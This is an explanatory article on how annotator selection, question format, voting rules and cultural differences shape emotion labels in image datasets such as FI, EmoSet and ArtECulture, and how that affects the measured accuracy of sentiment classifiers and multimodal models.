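# Bias and cultural variation in human emotion labels for images, and the effect on automated sentiment models

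## What an emotion label on an image records

Image sentiment models are programs that assign a feeling to a picture. Some return an emotion word such as sadness or awe, while others return only a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). *EmoSet* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists opinion mining, advertising, mental health and hate detection among their uses. The models learn from pictures that people (annotators, or raters) have labeled, and labels of the same kind later determine whether a model's answer counts as right.

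Raters do not always agree on the emotion in an image, and sometimes raters from different countries disagree. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) gathered separate labels for the same artworks from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Chinese speakers labelled a picture of a solitary figure watching the moon as sadness, because they saw loneliness in the figure, while English and Arabic speakers labelled it contentment. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split over white lanterns, which suggest mourning to viewers in East Asia and calm or even festivity to people elsewhere. None of these labels is a mistake, but a program trained on the Chinese labels would do badly on a test built from the English ones, and no one could tell why from the score alone.

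### From the picture to the test score

FI and EmoSet are two widely used collections of images with emotion labels. You, Luo and colleagues built FI from Flickr and Instagram pictures and described it in *Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (2016). In 2023, Yang and colleagues built EmoSet, which is about five times larger.

Researchers already sort the pictures by emotion when they collect them. Quanzeng You and colleagues searched the two sites for eight English emotion words and collected over 3 million pictures, each with the search word as its provisional label. They then deleted any picture whose tags named two different emotions. Yang and colleagues expanded the eight words to 810 using English dictionaries. In both cases, the candidates are mostly pictures that somebody had described with an English feeling word, and a photograph with an Arabic caption,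 or none, was much less likely to be included.

Recruitment further narrows the range of reactions that labels record. You and colleagues tested each applicant on 20 pictures from ArtPhoto, an older set of 806 art photographs whose owners had supplied the emotion labels. Applicants had to match the owner's label at least half the time, and 225 of more than 1,000 did. For EmoSet, applicants had to score above 30 on an empathy questionnaire and match the FI labels on at least 85 of 100 pictures; the team hired 60 people who did. Such tests exclude people who click at random, but they also exclude attentive people whose reactions differ from those of earlier raters, and a low score doesn't distinguish the two. Some of the preferences of the ArtPhoto picture owners may therefore have carried over into FI, and some of FI's into EmoSet.

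An emotion label also depends on the question the annotator was asked. Quanzeng You and colleagues first tried a forced choice, in which the annotator must pick one emotion from a fixed list, but even members of their own laboratory found this hard. They switched to verification labelling, which shows the annotator one candidate emotion, such as anger, and asks whether the picture makes them feel it, yes or no. Yang and colleagues also used verification labelling.

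A picture entered FI if at least three of five workers said yes, and EmoSet if more than seven of ten did. You and colleagues submitted 90,000 pictures to their workers for FI and kept 23,308. They kept almost half of the contentment pictures (5,374 of 11,000), but only 1,266 of 11,000 for anger and 1,032 of 13,000 for fear. Some of the discarded pictures must have carried an irrelevant tag. Others divided the workers, and these are missing from the data for any program trained on FI. This kind of filtering is widespread. According to the review *Affective Image Content Analysis* (2021), the makers of two large sentiment collections dropped every picture that drew a neutral label or opposite verdicts. She, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 20 trained annotators remove emotionally ambiguous pictures for *AICA-Bench*, a recent test of AI models.

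Training adjusts a program to bring its answers closer to the surviving labels. In 2016, Quanzeng You and colleagues took a network that could already recognise 1,000 kinds of object, gave it a new final layer with eight outputs, and trained it on 80% of the FI pictures. They used 5% for checks during training and held back 15% for the test. The network matched the workers' labels on 2,034 of 3,490 test pictures (58.3%). In 2023, the best network that Yang and colleagues tried reached 78.4% on EmoSet's own test pictures.

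Those test pictures came from the same searches as the training pictures, and the same screened raters labelled them under the same voting rule. The 78.4% measures agreement with those raters. It does not measure how well a program performs under covariate shift, when it is given different kinds of image, or under concept shift, when other people label the same image differently.

Since then, general AI models that take images and text and answer in text (multimodal models) have taken over much of this work, sometimes including the labelling. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the 132,664 artworks in EmoArt, and ten trained annotators checked a sample. *Attribute-Grounded Selective Reasoning for Artwork Emotion Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they accepted 91.47% of the emotion labels. Accepting a label is probably easier than choosing one unprompted, so this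 figure does not measure how often the annotators would have chosen the same word themselves.

### Whose feeling the label describes

An emotion label on an image can record expressed emotion, which is what a viewer thinks a person in the image is feeling, or evoked emotion, which is what the viewer feels on seeing the image. An annotator shown a photograph of a clown grinning out of a dark doorway could honestly give a positive label, happiness, for the clown's expression and a negative one, fear, for their own reaction.

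Yang and colleagues used software to classify the facial expressions in EmoSet's images and found that happiness was the most common expression in images that evoke fear. They suspect these are sinister or spooky smiles, but the software may have misread some grimaces as smiles.

Image collections that don't separate the emotion a picture expresses from the emotion it evokes end up with labels that mix the two. *EEmo-Bench* (2025) found that the labels on its Flickr pictures were often mixed in this way, and had 15 people relabel all 1,960 pictures for evoked emotion alone. Emotion6, an older Flickr set, instead left out pictures with obvious facial expressions, according to *EEmo-Logic* (2026).

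Raters agree more easily on the emotion a picture expresses than on the emotion it evokes. For *EmoGenie*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 15 labels for each of 6,400 AI-generated pictures, asking about expressed emotion for half the pictures and evoked emotion for the other half. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.682 for expressed emotion and 0.449 for evoked emotion. The comparison is rough because the two halves used different pictures and different lists of emotions. Higher agreement on expressed emotion is to be expected, since raters all see the same face, while a reaction also depends on the rater.

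Programs may also confuse the emotion a picture shows with the emotion a viewer feels. When She and colleagues covered the faces in 500 pictures, the score for naming the emotion fell by 11.1%, even though they had kept only pictures whose emotion was still apparent from the rest of the scene. A model that relies this heavily on faces may well answer "happiness" for a picture of a happy clown when asked how the viewer feels.

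### Emotion lists and rating scales

Most collections offer annotators one of two lists of emotions. One, by the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It comes from research on facial expressions. Ekman asked people in a preliterate community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. According to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. Many psychologists concluded that the six are universal.

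The other list, from a 2005 study by Joseph Mikels and colleagues, has four pleasant emotions (amusement, awe, contentment, excitement) and four unpleasant ones (anger, disgust, fear, sadness). It was based on people's reactions to pictures, so Xing and colleagues used it for evoked emotion and Ekman's list for expressed emotion. The choice of list limits what an annotator can report. A viewer who feels awe before a glacier has to choose happiness or surprise on Ekman's list, while Mikels' list has no label for surprise. Some newer projects add an option for emotions not on the list, such as "other" in ArtECulture.

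Rating scales replace emotion words with numbers, usually from 1 to 9. Valence measures how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal measures how calm or stirred up it is. Dai and colleagues use the two scales to sort 14 emotions into four groups: unpleasant and stirred up (such as anger), unpleasant and calm (such as sadness), pleasant and stirred up (such as amusement), and pleasant and calm (such as contentment). Some emotions have no obvious place. Dai and colleagues count surprise as pleasant, but Yang and colleagues count it as neutral when they group facial expressions. The same surprised face could therefore get a different sentiment label in different projects, even if its emotion label stayed the same.

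Yang and colleagues convert emotions to sentiment by counting Mikels' first four emotions as positive and the other four as negative. Their network scored 78.4% on the eight emotions and 94.6% on the two sentiments, where mistaking disgust for fear, for example, no longer counts as an error. Some disagreement between raters disappears too. If one group sees awe and another contentment, both labels become positive. The disagreement over the moon-watcher remains, because sadness is negative and contentment is positive. The conversion never produces a neutral label, because Mikels' list has no neutral emotion.

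### Counting votes

Most collections count the annotators' votes and keep only the majority label for each image. A collection can instead keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each emotion. In this invented example, five annotators label four images, each choosing one emotion per image.

| Picture | Contentment | Sadness | Fear | Majority label | Label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
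| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | contentment | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | contentment | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 | sadness | 0% / 80% / 20% |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | none | 40% / 40% / 20% |

Pictures A and B get the same majority label, although two of the five people looking at B felt sad. A collection that requires a majority would drop D.

Krippendorff's alpha puts a number on how far annotators agree. It compares the disagreement they show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

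alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each picture has five votes, which make ten pairs. Across the four pictures, 18 of the 40 pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.45. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated by pairing all 20 votes regardless of picture: 116 of the 190 possible pairs disagree, or 0.61. Alpha is 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.61, about 0.26. If the builders discard picture D, the hardest one, alpha rises to about 0.44, even though the annotators are no more reliable than before.

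In practice, alpha is low even after this kind of filtering. For ArtECulture, Chen and colleagues kept only pictures with a majority in all three language groups, but still report an alpha of 0.309 for English speakers, 0.324 for Chinese speakers and 0.306 for Arabic speakers. On average, the most common emotion received between 70% and 76% of the votes. A low alpha does not show whether the raters were careless or felt different things.

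A single label seems to record even less when more people vote on each picture. For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) took 10,344 pictures from FI and EmoSet and asked 20 people per picture to mark every emotion they felt. The most popular emotion got votes from more than half of the 20 people in only 47.44% of the pictures. That emotion matched the picture's original label in 48.49% of cases. The team had chosen about half of the pictures because at least one of three AI models rejected the original label, so this figure does not give an error rate for FI and EmoSet.

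Label distributions can also show differences between countries that majority labels miss. In *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces*, Indian and American participants labelled the emotion of the same faces. For one moderately threatening face, 77.5% of the Americans chose neutral and 12.5% chose happy, while 43.5% of the Indians chose neutral and 38.5% chose happy. Neutral was the most common label in both countries, so a dataset that stored only the top label would show no difference.

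### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Researchers making comparisons like these nearly always assign people to cultures by country or first language. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) covered 90 papers, of which 37 used geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. The reasons are mostly practical. Recruitment websites can quickly filter people by country or language, and a study that collects written explanations in Arabic needs Arabic speakers anyway.

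The annotator groups are narrower than their names suggest. Among the new annotators that Chen and colleagues hired for ArtECulture, 73.9% of the Arabic speakers lived in Egypt and 69.1% of the English speakers lived in the UK. The "Arabic" labels therefore come largely from Egypt and are weak evidence of how people in Morocco or the Gulf would respond. The Arabic word for contentment also may not cover quite the same feelings as the English word, in which case a difference in vocabulary would look like a difference in emotion.

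Country is also an imprecise proxy for culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that national borders flatten overlapping and contested identities and leave out diasporas. The best figure on variation within countries comes from outside emotion research. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Those studies can't establish whether reactions to images vary in the same way, but if they do, age, religion or city may separate two raters more than nationality does. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) found that 28% of the 57 papers it examined acknowledged that their proxy for culture was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

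### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call emotion labels biased may mean different things. Sometimes they mean annotator error, such as clicking the wrong button, losing attention, or naming the emotion of a person in the image when asked about one's own. Attention checks help with these errors, and so do extra votes, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out.

Extra votes do not help if the annotators are an unrepresentative group. The survey *Affective Computing for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multimedia Data* (2019) notes that about 100 college students rated each picture in early psychology picture sets. Even if each student answered carefully, a thousand more would still give only students' reactions. Finding this bias requires comparing the raters with the population the labels are supposed to describe.

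The third complaint is that one group's view is treated as everyone's. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* reports that in the 2010s critics of research on basic emotions objected that key findings rested on a narrow sample of human cultures. The complaint can apply even when raters are careful and perfectly represent their own population. Suppose a flawless sample of Chinese viewers labels the moon-watcher "sadness". The label is correct for China, but it becomes biased when a developer stores it as the picture's emotion and marks a program wrong for answering "contentment" to a user in Cairo. Pooling the world's viewers and taking a majority vote would not fix this, because the largest group would then decide the answer for everyone else.

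## How differences between raters become classifier errors

An image sentiment model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Once trained, it reproduces its annotators' choices, even for users who would have labelled the same pictures differently. A little probability notation makes clear where the resulting errors come from and which ones a developer can easily correct.

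### What can change between two populations

Two probabilities describe a labelled image collection. P(image) is the probability that a given image appears. P(label | image), the probability of the label given the image, is the share of people in a population who would give the image that label. The source population supplied the training images and labels, and the target population is the one the classifier later serves.

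Under covariate shift, P(image) differs between source and target while P(label | image) stays the same, as when a model trained on holiday snapshots has to sort news photographs. Under concept shift, P(image) stays the same while P(label | image) differs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article about a town council, which is local news to the town's own newspaper but not to a newspaper abroad, though neither newspaper is mistaken.

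Covariate shift and concept shift usually occur together among real users. People in Cairo upload different photographs from people in London, and they may also feel differently about some of the same ones, so a drop in accuracy on Cairo's photographs could come from either change. Researchers can isolate concept shift by asking both groups to label identical images. P(image) is then the same for both groups, so any difference in their labels, beyond chance differences in which raters took part, is concept shift. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point, showing that when several people label the same inputs, the covariate-shift term drops to zero and leaves a disagreement that researchers can measure directly.

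Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a two-label classifier can do when it moves to a new population:

target error ≤ source error + difference in images + difference in labels

The source error is how often the classifier's labels differ from the source population's. The difference in images is zero when both populations label the same pictures. The difference in labels is how often the two populations disagree about the same picture. Ben-David and colleagues expected the label term to be small because, for instance, users mostly agree on what counts as spam, and they concentrated on measuring the difference in inputs. That expectation is much less safe for the emotions that images evoke.

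A remedy for one kind of shift can do nothing for the other. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes this argument about medical images, where patient groups may differ in how common a disease is, in how it looks on a scan, or in how doctors label it. If a developer adds thousands of Egyptian photographs to an emotion dataset and has the usual British raters label them, P(image) changes but P(label | image) still reflects British judgments.

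### Answering habits and readings of particular images

Concept shift can come from a response tendency, which is a group's habit of choosing some answers more often whatever the image shows. It can also come from different interpretations of particular images, such as the white lanterns that suggest mourning to some viewers and calm to others.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these in a statistical model of a single rater's label:

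| Part of the label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Shared meaning (μ) | how the population as a whole reads the item |
| Personal reading (δ) | a lasting difference in how this rater reads this item |
| Difficulty (β) | ambiguity that affects every rater |
| Rater's tendency (ρ) | a habit that this rater carries across items |
| Momentary noise (σ) | tiredness, distraction, a slip of the mouse |

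Their model concerns individuals, but it carries over to groups if δ and ρ stand for what a group's members have in common. Individual tendencies are easy to find. In one of the datasets from *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often.

A developer can correct a pure response tendency with recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities by the same rule for every image. Suppose group B's odds of choosing sadness over contentment are twice group A's on every picture. A model trained on A's labels gives one picture a 45% chance of sadness and a 55% chance of contentment. Doubling the odds raises the chance of sadness to 62%, so the model's answer changes to sadness. For a picture with a 5% chance of sadness, the same step gives under 10%, and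 the answer remains contentment. The developer needs only enough labels from B to estimate the ratio between the two groups' odds.

Recalibration fails when the groups differ over particular images. Suppose B labels ten pictures sad that A labels contented, and labels ten others contented that A labels sad. Both groups use each word equally often, so there is no overall tendency to correct. Making the model predict sadness more often may correct some of the first ten pictures, but it won't correct the other ten and may cause errors on pictures the groups agreed on. Fixing these errors requires labels from B on pictures like the disputed ones. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

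Indian participants chose "happy" more often than Americans for a moderately threatening face. They may have responded to something in that face, or they may choose "happy" more often in general. Researchers need ratings of many unrelated images to tell which.

Training can also amplify a small bias among raters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then gave "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The amplification depended on noise in the labels. With accurate labels altered so that 53% were "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. With random labels, 53% of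 them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when the images don't help predict the label. Emotion labels on images are also noisy, so a slight bias among raters could become a strong one in the model.

### A model that scores 90% for one group and 74% for another

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, each labeled positive or negative, the majority labels of groups A and B agree on 80 images and differ on 20. A model trained on A's labels matches them on 90 images. Its errors are spread evenly, so by A's labels it is wrong on 8 of the 80 images where the groups agree and 2 of the 20 where they differ.

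| | Model gives A's label | Model gives the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Groups agree (80 images) | 72, right for both | 8, wrong for both |
| Groups differ (20 images) | 18, right for A only | 2, right for B only |

Scored against group A's labels, the model is right on 72 + 18 = 90 images. Scored against group B's labels, it is right on 72 + 2 = 74, a proportion of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The images are the same in both cases, and neither group has made a mistake.

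B's score depends on where the model's ten errors fall. If all ten are on images the groups agree about, B's score drops to 70%, the lowest that Ben-David and colleagues' limit allows (an error of 0.1 + 0 + 0.2). If all ten are on disputed images, the model's answers on those ten match B's labels, and B's score is 90%. With eight emotions instead of two sentiments, an error on a disputed image is less likely to match B's label. If the errors are scattered at random over the images and over the other seven emotions, B's score is about 72%.

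Better training on A's labels helps B only up to a point, since a model that matched A perfectly would still score 80% for B. No model can match both groups' labels, because any single answer to a disputed picture is wrong for at least one of them. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%.

A developer who has only A's labels sees none of this, because the test labels, like EmoSet's, come from the same raters as the training labels, and the model scores 90%. The test can even favour the wrong model. Suppose one model's ten errors all fall on images where A and B agree, while a rival gets 12 images wrong by A's labels, all of them disputed. The first model scores 90% for A and 70% for B, and the rival scores 88% for A and 92% for B. The rival is two points worse on A's test but 22 points better for B. Only labels from B would reveal this, and researchers who have run such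 tests on real collections have measured losses in accuracy.

### What happens when the raters are pooled

Hiring raters from both groups does not help much if the developer then takes a majority vote. Suppose five people label each image, four from group A and one from group B, and each votes with their own group. Whenever the groups disagree, A's label wins four votes to one, so the final labels are the same as if A had labelled the images alone.

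Real groups are rarely unanimous. If 70% of group A sees a disputed picture as positive and 70% of group B sees it as negative, the majority vote of four raters from A and one from B will be negative, matching B's majority view, about 27% of the time. Chance matters less in a larger panel, so with 55 raters in the same proportion, the vote is negative only about 3% of the time. Adding raters usually improves labels, but here it makes them match B's view less often.

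Quality checks can have the same effect earlier. If group A had supplied the labels for EmoSet's entry test, a careful member of B, who matches A on about 80 pictures in 100, would usually fall short of the required 85. Some methods for combining votes estimate each rater's reliability from the votes instead of using a fixed pass mark, but they can also wrongly rate a consistent minority as unreliable. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that takes raters' backgrounds into account, because the views of groups that systematically disagree with the majority are otherwise likely to disappear from the combined labels.

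The size of this effect varies in real datasets. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the combined labels to see how well the combined labels represented different social groups. The average agreement score was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26.

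### The highest score a single answer can reach

Even within one group, disagreement between viewers limits the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same answer. If 60% of viewers feel contentment at a picture and 40% feel sadness, the best single answer is "contentment", which is wrong for 40% of viewers. Across a collection, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of votes for each picture's most popular label. For the four invented pictures in the earlier vote-counting table, that average is 70%. In ArtECulture it was only slightly higher, so a model that predicted the most popular label for every picture would still be wrong for roughly a quarter of the individual votes.

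Some of those votes are slips that the voters themselves would take back. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove them. Some collections had asked the same person the same question twice, which let the team estimate how often people depart from their usual answer. Where there were no repeats, they used a statistical estimate instead. They then imagined a model that predicted every majority label perfectly and calculated how often it would match people's stable opinions:

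| Task | Match with individual votes | Match with stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Everyday objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |

By the usual test, this model would score 100% on all three tasks. The credibility figure is the least reliable, because it is based on 50 articles and no questions were repeated. The adult-content task did include repeated questions, and the correction barely changed its figure, so most of the disagreement was between people who meant their answers. These ceilings come from the labels, so a stronger model cannot exceed them unless it gives different people different answers.

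Disagreement between raters also limits how well a model can predict emotion labels from facial expressions. In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) asked 60 Western and 60 East Asian participants to name the emotion in thousands of computer-generated facial movements. They then tested how well seven published theories linking facial movements to emotions predicted these labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because participants gave different names to the same face, no theory based on facial movements alone could average more than 0.88. The theories averaged 0.68, and predicted Western participants' labels better for disgust, fear and surprise but East Asian participants' labels better for happiness. The theories therefore fell short of a perfect score partly because of their own errors and partly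 because participants disagreed.

A ceiling averaged over a mixed population can hide differences between groups. In the worked example, if everyone votes with their own group and A outnumbers B four to one, a model that always gives A's label matches 100% of A's votes and 80% of B's, or 96% of all votes.

### Is the disagreement only noise?

All of this assumes that groups really differ, and adding raters helps show whether they do or whether the labels are just noisy. Suppose 40% of A's members and 60% of B's would call a picture sad. With 10 raters per group, the typical error in each measured share is about 15 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the gap or reverse it. With 100 raters the error is about 5 points and with 1,000 about 1.5, while the true gap stays at 20. (The error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n the number of raters.) If the measured gap were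 only noise, it would shrink towards zero along with the error. The exception is carelessness that follows a pattern, such as always clicking the first option, which does not cancel out and would look like a response tendency.

When few people rate each item, researchers can compare agreement within groups and between them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) did this in *Cross-replication Reliability*, using 4 million judgements of expressed emotion in the same face videos from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They measured agreement within each city with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, and devised a version of it for pairs of raters from different cities. Dividing the between-city figure by the geometric mean of the two within-city figures corrects for noise within each city.

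| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each | Agreement between | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Noise is a plausible explanation for most of the disagreement between the two cities about awe, because raters hardly agreed even with others in their own city. It is not a plausible explanation for contentment, because raters within each city agreed fairly well, while agreement between the cities was no better than chance.

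The raters in the two cities may have seen different things in the faces, or they may have understood "contentment" differently. The Kuala Lumpur raters also agreed unusually well on contemplation (0.75, against 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest), which could reflect a local rule of thumb. Wong and colleagues warn that unexpectedly high agreement among crowd raters can be a sign of collusion or overly simple guidelines.

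*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), a later analysis of the same project, added a fourth pool of raters, recruited internationally, and found that it had the lowest agreement on every emotion. Mixing groups that label emotions differently would lower agreement, although a mixed pool may also vary more in language and training.

Lasting disagreement may be between groups other than countries, or between individuals. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of labels on text, concluded that much of the variation came from how individual annotators reacted to particular items, and less from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. If the same is true of images, separate labels for each country would capture only part of the lasting disagreement, and two people from the same city could disagree as persistently as A and B.

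### One way of feeling treated as normal

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, argues that a system that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion does harm beyond its wrong answers, because its users learn that those ways are normal and, by implication, that others are not. Mohammad compares this to crude films in which every character expresses feelings in the same stock way, which viewers around the world may take as the standard. Mohammad also thinks majority voting makes the problem worse. The paper is mainly about text, but the argument also applies to images. If a photo service files a user's family pictures under "sad" when the user finds them peaceful, it implies each time that the user's own reading is wrong.

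Mohammad does not conclude that developers should keep every vote. Some minority answers are racist, malicious or mistaken, and someone has to decide which to discard. The worked example assumed that B's votes were legitimate, but in a real collection, a developer who sees one dissenting vote in five has to work out whether it came from a member of B, a prankster or someone who clicked the wrong button.

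The claim that users learn from such systems now has some experimental support. In the last stage of their study, Glickman and Sharot had a new group judge sets of faces, see the biased network's answer to each, and decide whether to change their own. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they were shown any of the network's answers. Once they were shown its answer after each judgement, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose to 56.3% on average and reached 61.4% in the final block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. The study shows that a model's bias toward one answer can pass to its users within a few hundred judgements. However, the task was narrow, with artificially blended faces, two possible answers and a correct answer fixed in advance, so the result does not show that people would change how they feel about a painting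 or a family photograph.

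## Experiments on how the question is asked

A group of raters can label the same picture differently when researchers change the question. The list of options, a caption beside the picture and the previous picture can all influence the label. So when labels differ between datasets from two countries, different questionnaires may be part of the reason.

### Yes or no to one proposed emotion

For EmoSet's verification labelling, Yang and colleagues used questions such as "Do you feel excitement when you see this picture?" Each question named the emotion whose search words were used to find the picture. They chose this format because people find it easier than picking one of eight emotions, and they argue that fewer choices may give more accurate results.

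Viewers can say yes to more than one emotion for the same image. Suppose 90% of viewers would say yes to awe at a photograph of a rocket launch, and 80% would say yes to excitement. If the photograph turned up in a search for "thrilling", annotators would be asked only about excitement, and the picture would probably enter the collection under that label. A program that predicts awe would then be counted as wrong, although more viewers would have agreed with it. Yang and colleagues assume in their work that each image evokes a single type of emotion, but they acknowledge that in reality several may occur at once.

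The voting rule determines how much annotators can disagree about a picture that passes. FI required three yes votes out of five, and EmoSet required more than seven out of ten. The table gives the chance that a picture passes each rule, assuming the annotators are drawn at random from a population and answer independently.

| Share of the population who would say yes | Chance of entering FI | Chance of entering EmoSet |
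|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 68% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

EmoSet's stricter rule gives more trustworthy labels, but it removes most pictures that divide people. A picture that everyone from one culture would accept and everyone from another would reject would have a 38% chance of entering EmoSet if the second culture supplied 30% of the annotators, and a 5% chance if it supplied half. If the picture did enter, its label would not show the disagreement. A test set built this way probably contains few of the pictures on which cultures differ most.

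Both You and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used entry tests that admitted only people who matched enough of an older collection's labels. This narrowed the range of views before anyone voted, so agreement between EmoSet's annotators and FI would be weak evidence that FI's labels are correct.

### Any number of emotions

Doubts about these labels grew when models began to give different answers. Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, tested seven multimodal models on difficult pictures from EmoSet and FI and on three smaller sets. They then had people review about 500 of the models' errors and choose the model's answer, the dataset's label, both or neither. When the model had the sentiment wrong, reviewers mostly chose the dataset's label. When the two answers shared a sentiment and a similar level of arousal, as fear and anger do,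 reviewers chose the model's answer more often than the dataset's.

MultiEmo-Bench, the 2026 relabelling of EmoSet and FI pictures, followed up this result on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 whether each of the 21,190 test pictures in the two collections could evoke the emotion on its label. They kept all 5,279 pictures for which at least one model answered no and added 5,065 for which all three answered yes, for a total of 10,344.

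The 20 annotators for each picture did not see the old label, and anyone who felt none of the eight emotions could tick "none of the above". The team screened workers for attention instead of agreement. Some trial pictures came with a question about which objects were visible, and anyone who answered one wrongly failed. The test also rejected people who gave the same emotion in 80% or more of their answers, or "none of the above" in half or more. This excluded people whose real reactions were that uniform, such as those who feel little when looking at stock photographs. Of 1,693 applicants, 442 qualified.

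People could tick as many emotions as they liked, but they ticked only about 1.15 per answer on average (236,998 votes from 206,880 answers). The variety in the new labels therefore comes mostly from different people feeling different things, rather than from one person feeling several things at once.

The most-voted emotion matched the old label for 48.49% of the pictures in MultiEmo-Bench. The rate would be higher for an ordinary sample, because pictures whose old labels were flagged as doubtful by models make up 51% of the benchmark but only about 25% of the original pool. If old and new labels never matched on a flagged picture, they must have matched on 99% of the others, and the rate for the whole pool would be about 74%. If the flags were unrelated to whether the labels matched, the rate would stay at 48%. So for between a quarter and a half of the test pictures in EmoSet and FI, the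 stored label is probably not the emotion that viewers most often report.

Pictures with the old label "anger" received on average 7.24 votes for fear and only 4.76 for anger. A picture of a snarling dog would produce this result, since the dog looks angry and the viewer feels afraid. Sentiment also shifted, mostly from negative to positive. On pictures labelled "sadness", 38% of the votes went to positive emotions, mainly contentment, while on pictures labelled "awe" only 6% went to negative ones. A picture that one person tagged with a word for sorrow may seem peaceful to many others.

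To check the new labels, the team took 120 pictures on which the new top emotion had beaten the old label by at least seven votes. They showed each picture to 50 new people and asked which of the two emotions they felt more. The new label won 56.57% of the answers and the old one 29.53%, with 8.03% for both and 5.87% for neither. The new labels were likely to win because the team picked only clear cases. It is more surprising that nearly a third of the answers still favoured the old ones.

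Chen and colleagues scored eleven models against three versions of the labels. The models rated each emotion from 0 to 100, and the highest rating counted as the answer. On 9.3% of the pictures, emotions had tied for the most votes. The team picked one of the tied emotions at random as the correct answer in the "single" version, while any of them counted as correct in the full version.

| Model | Old labels | New labels, single | New labels, ties allowed |
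|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.54% | 47.91% | 51.05% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.10% | 45.19% | 48.14% |
| GPT-4o | 40.38% | 42.99% | 45.90% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.12% | 41.97% | 44.90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.65% | 41.48% | 44.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.78% | 41.14% | 44.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.51% | 40.76% | 43.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 40.06% | 40.41% | 43.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.40% | 32.41% | 35.10% |
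| GPT-5 nano | 28.32% | 29.16% | 31.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25.78% | 24.38% | 26.51% |

GPT-5 gained 6.5 points, about 3.4 from the new labels and 3.1 from accepting more than one right answer. Three of the four Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes freely downloadable, scored lower on the new labels than on the old ones when only one answer was accepted. The claim that the old labels understate the models' ability therefore holds for the stronger models but not for some weaker ones.

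Selection also inflates the gain. GPT-5 helped to pick pictures whose old labels it or two other models had rejected, and a model that has rejected a label seldom rates that emotion highest. Selection cannot explain the whole gain, because GPT-5.1, which took no part in it, gained slightly more than GPT-5. The relabelling also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3-VL-4B came second on the old labels and fourth on the full new ones, while GPT-4o rose from sixth to third.

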